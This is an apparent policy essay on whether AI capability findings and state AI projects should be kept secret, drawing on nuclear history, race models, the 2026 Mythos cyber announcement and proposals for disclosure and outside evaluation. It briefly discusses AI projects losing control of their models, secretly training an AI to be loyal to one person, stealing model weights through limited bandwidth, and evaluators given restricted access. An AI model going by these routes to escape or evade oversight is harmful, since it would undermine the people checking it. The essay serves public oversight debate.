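Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a state AI project in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to become closely involved by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred leading researchers moving to a secure site. He argued that companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies and that nobody should trust a start-up's chief executive with superintelligence. He considered the government a safer owner because it has a constitution, courts and a chain of command. Those institutions are an advantage over a company's board, but the constitution did not help Engel find out what he was funding in 1944.

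In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for the US to acquire AGI first. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give those companies' orders its highest priority for supplies. Critics replied that the commission had published little evidence of a similar crash programme in China. But the commission made its proposal openly and asked Congress to create the project, so it was not asking for the secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

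In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied to such proposals by arguing that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power. If rivals believe this too, they have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leading project before it finishes. They add that a hurried project is more likely to lose control of its AI, and that a government that won the race might no longer need its citizens' consent.

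They also think the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the country gains 4p on average by holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) by racing, so it should hold back only if p is above two-thirds. Secrecy makes it hard for either side to be that confident. But if a country gained 5 by racing alone, racing would always be better. The disagreement over these proposals is largely about which set of numbers is more realistic.

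An agreement would also be harder to check than the one Fermi and Rabi suggested. A nuclear test releases radioactive debris that other countries can detect, but a company can train and use an AI model without producing any comparable sign.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considered whether Western companies should merge their efforts. A single project would end the race among them but might persuade China to race harder. It would give spies fewer targets, but each successful theft would be worth more. The effect on power was clearer, because a single project would remove the checks that rival companies can place on one another and on the government. Forethought therefore tentatively opposed a merger.

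### What the US government has started

The Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, is the closest thing to a megaproject that the US government has announced. The order that created it compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the Energy Department runs the mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. According to the department's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, since updated), the mission joins the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools into one system.

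The programme is very unlike the Manhattan Project in other ways. In July 2026 the department announced 278 projects involving 342 institutions, including universities and companies (ANI, *US DOE Unveils 278 AI-Driven Science Projects Under Genesis Mission*, 2026). The total had reached 297 by October (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The budget is also public, and several agencies contribute to it (Washenko, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026). The projects mostly apply AI to subjects such as nuclear energy, and they do not bring frontier developers under state control.

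People can also argue about the mission. Darío Gil, who leads it, has had to respond to reports that his office was taking money from other research. Engel had a similar question in 1945, and the War Department planned to satisfy him by telling him what the roads cost.

Still, a broad public programme can hide a narrow secret one. The Energy Department's laboratories already do classified weapons work, and a heading such as "AI for science" could conceal as much as "expediting production" did. No public evidence shows that officials have used the Genesis Mission this way.

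### How a company's report could start a megaproject

A frontier developer might privately tell the White House that one of its unreleased models can do most of its researchers' work, and that Chinese spies are trying to steal it. Officials could offer military-grade security, put the company first in line for chips and electricity, and classify parts of its research. They could do much of this under existing laws and contracts. After a few months, the company would be running a national project, possibly without any official having decided to start one.

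Funding would be a weaker obstacle to secrecy than it was in 1944, when Stimson had to brief congressional leaders to get money for the Manhattan Project. The largest American technology companies together spend several hundred billion dollars a year on data centres and other equipment, many times that project's whole cost. If companies paid for most of an AI megaproject, officials might never have to ask Congress for money. Legislators who want a say in it would therefore need a right to be briefed that doesn't depend on the budget.

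The company would also have more to gain from its warning than Einstein and Szilard did from theirs. Officials could ask a rival developer or the Commerce Department's testing centre to test the claim about the model. But they would have to rely on intelligence agencies to assess a claim about China's progress, and those agencies can be as wrong as the Allies were about Germany.

### Could such a project stay secret?

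A new state project on the scale Aschenbrenner imagined could hardly be a deep secret for long. AI researchers work for well-known companies, and many post their thoughts online. The companies' data centres need planning permission and enormous amounts of electricity, and customers use their products every day. If hundreds of researchers stopped publishing and moved to a guarded site, people would notice, much as a Soviet physicist noticed in 1942 that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing.

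A project that used a company's existing offices and computers would be much easier to hide. The Manhattan Project had to build factories because nobody had made enough plutonium or enriched uranium before. A frontier AI developer already has the equipment, so a change of purpose may need no new buildings. Outsiders would know that the company was still training powerful models, but not that the government had taken charge, what the newest model could do, or whose orders it would obey.

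Edmondson doubts that a secret like the one kept in 1944 would necessarily come out today. Congressional staff told her that some member would rush to the press, but she has found that senior members of the national security committees tend to keep quiet. Some intelligence activities still do not appear openly in the budget. An informed committee could therefore keep an AI project secret, or even press for more work on it, as the Joint Committee did with the hydrogen bomb.

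Both weapons projects took years, so a short debate beforehand would not have delayed them much. Defenders of a secret AI project could answer that AI develops much faster, and that a month of debate would use up a third of a three-month lead over a rival. This argument depends on how strong the evidence for the lead is, and it assumes that rivals would speed up if they learned of the project.

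## Does publicising dangerous AI capabilities speed up races and spread the danger?

Defenders of a secret AI project assume that rivals would work faster if they heard about it. Publicity could also help other people copy or misuse a dangerous capability. These dangers need separate evidence, because a rival may race harder without learning anything useful, and the information may help criminals who aren't part of any race.

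### What can others learn from an announcement?

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several forms in *Information Hazards* (2011). Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can be dangerous. A general idea can be dangerous even without details, since a skilled developer who hears that something is possible may work out how to do it. Drawing attention to a danger that is already public can also save an attacker from searching through other ways to do harm.

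In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system. Other developers learned that this was possible, and criminals learned that AI was worth trying, but neither group learned how to train such a model or where the flaws were.

Keeping quiet has risks too. Bostrom warned that an adversary who discovers a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. He also suggested that a country might be able to keep weapons secret only up to about one generation beyond its enemy's level. If so, developing new generations faster would give both sides more destructive weapons sooner without increasing the country's lead. This would weaken the case for a secret AI megaproject, since its supporters usually want to extend a lead. But Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious any of these harms are, so his categories are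 not enough to decide what to publish.

### A race in which ignorance is safer

The best-known argument that information makes races more dangerous is a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

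A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. When μ is low, the teams have similar capabilities, so a team can gain a lot by cutting its precautions.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others will do. This level can't exceed 1, and it depends on what the teams know:

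- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the biggest risks.
- If everybody knows every capability, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team.

If two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4, and each knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that its rival is only 0.1 behind and cuts its safety to 0.1, so the chance of disaster rises to 90%. But if the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.6, publicity removes a 10% risk, because the leader is far enough ahead to choose complete safety. The table shows the average risk over all possible pairs, and also covers a case where the teams dislike each other less and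 cutting precautions gains them more.

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the second case is an exception, in which publicity is safer than private knowledge. They add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

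Complete ignorance is the safest condition in both rows, but nobody can choose it now. In 2013 it was reasonable to say that AI researchers had little idea how close they were. A frontier developer in 2026 tests its models constantly and knows roughly what they can do. The realistic choice is between the conditions in the last two columns, which differ less in safety, and either can be the safer one.

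### When openness makes a race safer

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In their version, a state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)). They call m the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins more than 99% of the time if m is 50, but only about 65% of the time if m is 6.

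Luck changes the result because a state that cuts its precautions is no longer sure to gain much. In the plotted case, public information was more dangerous than private information only when m was above about 6. Below that, the extra caution of states that knew they were far apart outweighed the extra recklessness of states that knew they were close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology refines an existing one, because everybody knows what to do and the best-equipped state usually develops it first. Much of the progress in frontier AI is refinement of this kind, and several companies are close together in the lead, so the race models give some reason to worry about publicity. But nobody has measured decisiveness for AI, and a lucky research idea could still put a weaker company ahead.

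Both models are about what competitors know of each other, so neither is a reason to keep facts from a legislature whose members can hear them in a closed session. Rivals also learn from sources such as released AI systems, published test scores and staff who change employers, so an official announcement probably adds less to what they know than the change from private to public information does in the models.

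### Sputnik and the missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with two Cold War races. In one, publicity about a close rival sped up the race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, Americans learned that their rival was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, then pushed a delayed American programme forward, and the first US satellite went up four months later.

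Secrecy had the same effect on the missile race. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were making long-range missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959. In 1961 American officials learned that it had four, while the United States had 40. If they had known this earlier, they would have had less reason to hurry. American secrecy also prolonged the mistake. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had given President Eisenhower grounds to doubt that the Soviet Union was ahead, but he did not publish them, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed "missile gap" in 1960.

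However, the race continued after officials learned that the gap favoured the United States. By then the armed forces had plans, contractors had orders and members of Congress had factories in their districts. The country went on to build most of these missiles, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. The case is good evidence that secrecy can start a race, but it gives little support to the idea that disclosure can stop one.

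Khrushchev's boast also shows that a false claim can cause as much alarm as a true one. An AI company that exaggerates what its unreleased model can do, publicly or in a confidential report, could set off a race over a capability that does not exist.

### The physicists who stopped publishing

Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, who later drafted most of Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, asked fellow physicists not to publish research on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, refused. In April his team reported in *Nature* that splitting a uranium atom released several neutrons, which made a chain reaction look possible. The paper did not describe a bomb, but within days it prompted physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg to write to the German authorities about uranium. Officials in Berlin first met to discuss the subject before the end of the month.

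By the summer of 1940, American physicists had agreed to hold back sensitive papers. They withheld Enrico Fermi's finding that pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable. Fermi's figures might have exposed the error. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered, partly because German officials also thought that pure graphite would cost too much.

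The silence was much less effective at hiding the American project itself. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for reactions to a discovery he had made about uranium. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. From this he inferred the most important fact, that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to say so. His letter was probably not decisive, because spies had already sent Moscow a secret British report that judged a bomb feasible.

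Secrecy therefore hid a measurement for some time, but not the existence of the work. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing might also reveal that it was working on something secret, although the leading companies already publish so little about their training methods that outsiders would find the change harder to notice.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. In December an American advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings without the mutations or methods.

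The board wanted health officials and vaccine researchers to receive the missing details, but the US government found no quick, lawful way to share them with only those people. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the main conclusions of Fouchier's. The journals published the papers in May and June.

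Nobody is known to have used the papers to make a weapon. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since few people had the skill to repeat the work. An AI model that could coach novices would make such a paper more dangerous than it was in 2012.

Publicity about the experiments had some good effects. Flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on such work and extended it to about a year. The US government adopted a policy for reviewing research that could be misused. People could debate the experiments for months without knowing the mutations, because they knew what the altered virus could do.

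### What happens when a software flaw becomes public?

Software provides better evidence, because researchers can compare thousands of flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora and colleagues, found that once a flaw was public, the chance that the software company would release a fix at any given moment rose almost two and a half times.

Attackers also respond to disclosure. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose up to 100,000-fold.

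Secrecy had left people unknowingly exposed for most of a year, and publicity then attracted many new attackers. More attacks do not necessarily mean more victims, since an attack fails against anyone who has installed the fix. Both findings support the common compromise described earlier, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a deadline.

### What followed the Mythos announcement?

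The announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is the closest AI has come to a test of these arguments. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company disclosed what the model could do and published technical details of some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that could later be used to prove what the company had known without revealing it now.

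The publicity around Mythos may have affected when OpenAI released its own models and how it described them, but probably not whether they existed. OpenAI introduced a rival, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a week after Mythos was announced (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model*). That looks like a race, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the model "OpenAI's answer" to Mythos, but he also noted that OpenAI had started its programme of special access for security workers in February. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-5.5, later in April, and it could hardly have begun training that model in response to an announcement a few weeks old.

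The capability was also improving quickly before the announcement. In February, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than this trend predicted. Any effect of the announcement on research budgets would appear only in later models, and outsiders would struggle to separate it from the other reasons companies were hurrying.

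Competition did extend to officials. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI demonstrated its model to about 50 federal cybersecurity workers in Washington, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Both companies were talking with government agencies about who should get access. A company that wants officials to trust it may tell them more because its rival is doing the same.

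Defenders did repair many flaws. By Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Anthropic had also reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers who maintain free software. They had fixed 75, and some had asked the company to slow down.

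Most of this work depended on private access to the model and private reports, and some partners had been using Mythos for weeks before the public heard of it. Publicity seems to have helped mainly by persuading other organisations to search their own software with weaker models that anyone could buy. Anthropic, which sells those models, says this happened but gives no figures.

Outsiders have struggled to check Anthropic's figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that the company was asking for trust while refusing to release details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. That claim is less convincing, because Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. But his complaint about the details has some support. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data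 on software flaws, found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that almost five months after the launch, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed while its own dashboard showed 421. Among flaws that both Anthropic's model and the software's maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

### Did attackers benefit?

The early figures do not show a surge in attacks. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* counted 1,061 flaws found with AI, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. The number of newly published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, but attackers exploited about 200 within a month of publication, roughly as many as in earlier years.

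One of Garrity's measures was more worrying. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first confirmation that someone had exploited it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. The data also end in June, less than three months after the announcement, and evidence of an attack often appears long afterwards.

In late October a series of critical flaws became public, in what people called "Black October". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Even if AI caused all of it, it would not follow that the April announcement did. Attackers need a capable model, and by October they had many more to choose from. A criminal who had never heard of Mythos could have learned what newer models could do by trying them.

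Governments reacted to the announcement more visibly than criminals did. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned the largest banks the same day. But American officials had been discussing the model with Anthropic before the public knew of it, so they did not need the publicity to act. The publicity probably mainly affected everyone else, including smaller banks, foreign governments and the legislators who could now ask questions.

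In October China proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting AI tools that find flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The draft came six months after the Mythos announcement and after many other incidents, so any connection to that announcement is a guess.

### How soon did open models catch up?

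Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a dangerous capability becomes much harder to control once such a model has it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, could hack about as well as the best closed models could 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025 the delay was 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, compared the later GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and found a similar delay.

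GLM-5.2 matched models that came out before Mythos, so the shorter delay can't be used to judge the announcement's effect. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a better test. It appeared on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights later that month. CAISI (2026) tested it jointly with the British institute on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that Mythos was the first model to break into completely. Kimi K3 broke in completely in one of ten attempts.

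Kimi K3 completed that simulation once but still trailed the best American models, which completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The models had to turn each flaw into an attack that let the attacker run any program. The best American models succeeded with 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 with none.

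A model of this size takes months to plan and train, so Moonshot had probably started on Kimi K3 before April. The announcement might have encouraged Moonshot to work on hacking, but general progress in coding would explain the evidence just as well.

Moonshot later moved in the opposite direction, removing data about hacking from the training material for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81% on the company's hacking test, higher than its predecessor but below the 90.5% scored by a similar version without the restrictions. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that extended "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reported. A company can avoid extending the frontier only if it knows where the frontier is, and it knows largely because other developers and government testers publish their results. Here a competitor used public knowledge of capabilities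 to hold back, which fits the argument of Emery-Xu and colleagues that states are often willing to develop a technology safely when they know they are well behind.

### Do system cards change anything?

Developers usually describe a new model's tests and risks in a document called a system card. If publicity about capabilities were a major cause of races or misuse, system cards would be an obvious place to look for the effect, but nobody seems to have measured such an effect.

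It would be hard to measure whether publishing a system card increases misuse. Most system cards come out with the model, so anyone who reads that a model can write malicious code can also ask it to. An increase in misuse could come from the document, the model or the news coverage. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview when hardly anyone could use the model, which makes it easier to separate the card's effect from the model's. But the company made its announcement at the same time, so the effect of the news coverage would still be hard to rule out.

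Because Google delayed publishing safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it could compare attempts at misuse before and after publication, but outsiders do not have the records. Until a company makes such a comparison, claims that system cards help attackers or make rivals more careful are mostly inference.

### Why a capability level and a method need different answers

Officials can publish a model's capability level without publishing its method. For example, they could report that a model broke into a simulated company network in six attempts out of ten, but withhold the commands it used. If they withhold both because the method is dangerous, they keep much more secret than they need to.

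The danger of publishing a method depends on whether people can defend themselves against it. A prompt that gets past a model's filters stops working when the developer improves them, much as a software flaw stops being useful to attackers once users install the fix. A training method that gives a model a dangerous ability is harder to take back, because other developers can keep using it.

A capability level goes out of date faster. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 2026 two newer OpenAI models could break into a much better protected network in every completed run. If open-weight models follow within about half a year, hiding a capability level protects people for a few months at most. During those months, it also keeps hospitals and small banks, among others, from learning about a capability they could have been preparing for.

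Publishing a capability level can still do harm when almost nobody thought it possible, as with Joliot-Curie's findings on neutrons. Publishing a very specific level can also direct attackers to a target. Criminals would know where to look if they read that a model can disable one brand of hospital equipment, even if the report left out every technical detail. The hospitals should therefore hear about it before the public does.

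The race models are a reason to be careful about publishing exact capability scores. Two nearly level developers could learn from such scores how small the gap between them is, and in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowledge makes the leader give up its precautions. A rival would learn much less about its position from a statement that a model has passed a fixed danger threshold, but a legislator could still ask what the government intends to do in response.

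## How much of a decision can be made public, and when?

Officials who halt an AI model can publish some parts of the case and withhold others. The case has six parts: the existence of a finding, its severity, the evidence for it, the technical method, the measure officials took, and its legal basis. Publishing or withholding any part can do harm, and which does more harm may change within weeks.

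### The harm in publishing or hiding each layer

Revealing that a finding exists tells attackers and rivals that something is possible. But if officials hide its existence, outsiders can't ask about it. US agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) suggests that such refusals can be acceptable if people have openly discussed the permitted grounds and somebody checks that officials use no others. For AI, this would require a published list of reasons for concealing a finding.

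An early estimate of severity may be wrong. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws in free software as serious. Human experts had checked 1,752 of them and agreed that 62.4% of those were serious, according to Anthropic. But a hospital needs some indication of a danger's severity to decide whether to postpone other work to prepare for it.

The evidence often reveals the method too, but withholding the evidence makes it harder for scientists to notice a badly designed test. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers publish their overall results and give only vetted outsiders the sensitive material needed to repeat a study. A government could do the same with the evidence for a halt.

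Announcing a measure too early can defeat it. If the police publish the date of a raid on the mafia, they will find nobody there. That reason for secrecy disappears after the raid, and a government has less reason to hide a halt once the company has complied. But officials may claim that even small details reveal important secrets. In 1980 the activist Morton Halperin sued for the names and fees of private lawyers who worked for the CIA. The agency replied that an analyst could infer the size of an operation from a large legal bill. The judge accepted this, although the reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books found it implausible. An agency could use similar reasoning to withhold almost any fact about a halt, and customers or rival companies can't challenge a measure they don't know about.

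Naming the legal basis could occasionally reveal the subject of a finding, for example if officials cited a law on biological weapons. Usually the main risk of naming it is that somebody will sue. If officials hide it, people with a good case may not realise they have one.

### One finding over a year

Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can exploit a flaw in one manufacturer's software to take control of the pumps in water treatment plants. Officials repeat the test and order the developer to stop using the model. The manufacturer releases a fix on day 20, and by day 30 most plants have installed it. The table shows what officials could reasonably publish.

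| Layer | Day 1 | Day 30 | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A model can attack infrastructure | The target was water plants | The full history |
| Severity | A provisional rating | A rating revised after outside tests | The final rating and the earlier ones |
| Evidence | Nothing, but a few legislators and outside testers see it | How often the attack succeeded | The full test record |
| Method | Nothing, but the manufacturer gets it | Nothing, but plants' security staff get it | The details, unless many plants still can't install the fix |
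| Measure | The order | The order and any changes | The order and the advice behind it |
| Legal basis | The law cited | The law cited | The government's full legal reasoning |

On day 1, the word "infrastructure" helps attackers little because it covers thousands of products. Naming water pumps would narrow their search, so the plants should hear before the public does. By day 30, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software and work out what the manufacturer changed. Official silence then does little to protect plants that haven't installed the fix, and publicity might get them to install it sooner.

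The year-1 record might show that officials had made a mistake, perhaps because the attack worked only after the testers switched off a protection that real plants use. An outside tester with access on day 1 could have found this within days. If the company had to wait for publication, it would have lost the use of its model for a year. Some people outside the executive circle therefore need the evidence long before the public gets it.

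For a finding with no fix, such as a way to make a virus more deadly, the method could stay secret in all three columns. The other rows would need only small changes, such as a vaguer description of the evidence.

### Proposals for AI

The Cato Institute wanted the government to publish the August framework's definitions and criteria because an official test is meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. People can't judge that opinion without knowing who tested the model and what the testers looked for. The institute also asked whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the resulting damage if the government had approved its model.

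One objection to publishing tests is that companies could train their models to pass them. Schools face a similar problem with exams, so they publish the syllabus but keep the questions secret. A government could announce that it tests whether a model can break into a protected network, but keep secret which network it uses.

Publishing criteria doesn't reveal test results. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that the public be told when a frontier developer first observes a major new capability. The company would not have to explain how it achieved the capability, and the government's AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, could make the announcement without naming the company. Developers would also publish their safety cases (arguments that a model won't cause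 a catastrophe) with sensitive parts removed.

Kokotajlo and Ball had disagreed about SB 1047, a Californian AI bill that the governor vetoed, but they agreed that it is incompatible with a republic for only the companies and perhaps a few top officials to know about extremely capable systems. Under their proposal, however, each company's own safety plan defines a major capability, so a company could avoid announcements by defining it narrowly. Hiding the company's name might also make every developer suspect that a rival was ahead, which could worsen a race.

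*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests more precise questions about the models that companies use themselves, such as whether a model usually works without human direction for minutes, hours or days, and how many of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It recommends publishing summaries and giving more sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. It advises caution with figures on how much computing power a company devotes to its internal models, because news of a sudden increase might push competitors to do the same.

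Kokotajlo's group has since gone much further in a plan called AI 2040. In it, the United States and China agree to control the pace of AI development and to make almost all frontier research public, including the code and the experiments. Model weights and some of the training data would remain inside secure data centres. Research centres could send out only about one megabyte of data per second, to make stealing weights harder. A thief using all of that capacity could still copy a one-terabyte model in about 12 days, so guards would have to notice the attempt.

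The group favours openness mainly because it thinks governments would make better decisions. Officials who regulate a company in secret depend on experts who work for it or its competitors, whereas anybody could criticise a public safety case. The group also thinks that openness would make it harder for a company or government to abuse its power, for instance by secretly training an AI to be loyal to one person. Companies would also have less reason to race for discoveries that their rivals could immediately copy.

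The security objection is that a hidden project could copy them too. The group accepts this, and guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under its plan, compared with 47% if researchers worked inside a secure site and published only edited reports, and 14% if they could neither leave nor communicate with outsiders. If these guesses are right, moderate secrecy would protect surprisingly little, and only extreme isolation would protect most of the research. But the group favours openness and admits that it lacks security expertise.

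An evaluator at METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, welcomed the plan in Planned Obsolescence but wrote that companies would have to give up extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. Without the agreement, the United States would give this up and get no Chinese research in return. The plan is therefore a poor guide to what officials should publish during a sudden halt today, though its argument about expert criticism still applies.

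### Release on a fixed date

If a publication date is fixed in advance, the information comes out on that date unless officials act to keep it secret for longer. Anthropic, for example, publishes a software flaw after the usual 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner. In the water example, the details would be due around day 65. The Federal Reserve similarly delays naming banks that borrow from it.

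Outsiders also need to know that something is awaiting release. *Epistemic Norms* suggests registering a restriction and the reason for it immediately, then releasing the material once the risk has fallen. Officials could add a cryptographic hash of the test record, as Anthropic did with unrepaired flaws, so anyone could later check that the record had not changed. The hash would not show that the record was true or that it included every failed test.

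Delayed release can backfire if officials write less down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that civil servants who expect citizens to request their documents may discuss sensitive matters aloud instead. A release date is of little use unless officials must also keep proper records.

### Who decides what comes out?

Sagar (2013), in *Secrets and Leaks*, identified a problem with all such schemes. Legislators and judges lack the information to assess whether disclosure would be harmful, so they usually rely on the executive that holds the secret. But the executive has a stake in that assessment, since it could decide that only the tests that contradict its order are too dangerous to release.

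Briefing a few legislators does not solve this. In his review of the book, *Before You Reboot the NSA, Think About This*, Posner points out that some members of Congress knew about torture and mass surveillance under President George W. Bush but could not legally tell the public. Sagar adds that a small group of secret overseers would be no easier for citizens to judge than the officials they oversee. He concludes that unauthorised leaks are the main way to expose wrongdoing, though he calls this "bitter medicine" and would justify them only under strict conditions. For example, a leak must not pose a disproportionate threat to public safety, and leaking an attack method easily could.

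In a review of *Secrets and Leaks*, Aftergood (2014) replied that officials sometimes do correct one another. Between 1996 and 2012, an executive-branch panel reviewed agencies' decisions to keep information classified, and overturned 27% of them completely and another 41% in part. This is good evidence that agencies keep too much secret and that a reviewer with different incentives can help. But people can request a review only of documents they suspect exist, so we can learn little about deep secrets from the panel's record.

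Congress can also take the decision about disclosure away from the agency that holds the secret. In 1992 it passed a law that set up an independent review of records on President Kennedy's assassination, and the review led to the release of millions of pages, often over agencies' objections. But the assassination had happened 29 years earlier, and officials would probably fight harder to keep a recent order against an AI company secret.

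*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to companies. Independent evaluators would work inside a frontier developer with access like an employee's, and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether each removal affected their conclusions. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. Governments could adopt the same rule when publishing the evidence behind a halt. The public would still have to trust the evaluators, but the evaluators would have had no part in the decision.

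An outside review could reassure the public more than it should if the company restricts the reviewers' access. When METR prepared a report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI, the companies could remove any of the information they had shared. METR also had to justify its questions in advance, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. In Planned Obsolescence, a METR evaluator recalls a friend comparing this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators who spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach could not question the model involved.

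### What does a legislature need?

To debate a halt, a legislature needs to know that the finding exists, roughly how severe it is, what the measure is and what its legal basis is. This information needs to be public, because a member who learns it only in a secret briefing can't explain a vote to constituents or ask an outside expert for help.

Some legislators also need to check the evidence, which they can do in private. Brian Kogelmann's *Secret Government* argues that legislators should deliberate behind closed doors, provided that outsiders can hold them to account and the body has the right membership. Members could ask how often a test succeeded, whether anyone had repeated it and whether weaker models could do the same. The House members who questioned Lutnick about the June order asked for this kind of information. He could have given useful answers without describing Amazon's technique,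 which hardly any legislator needs to know.

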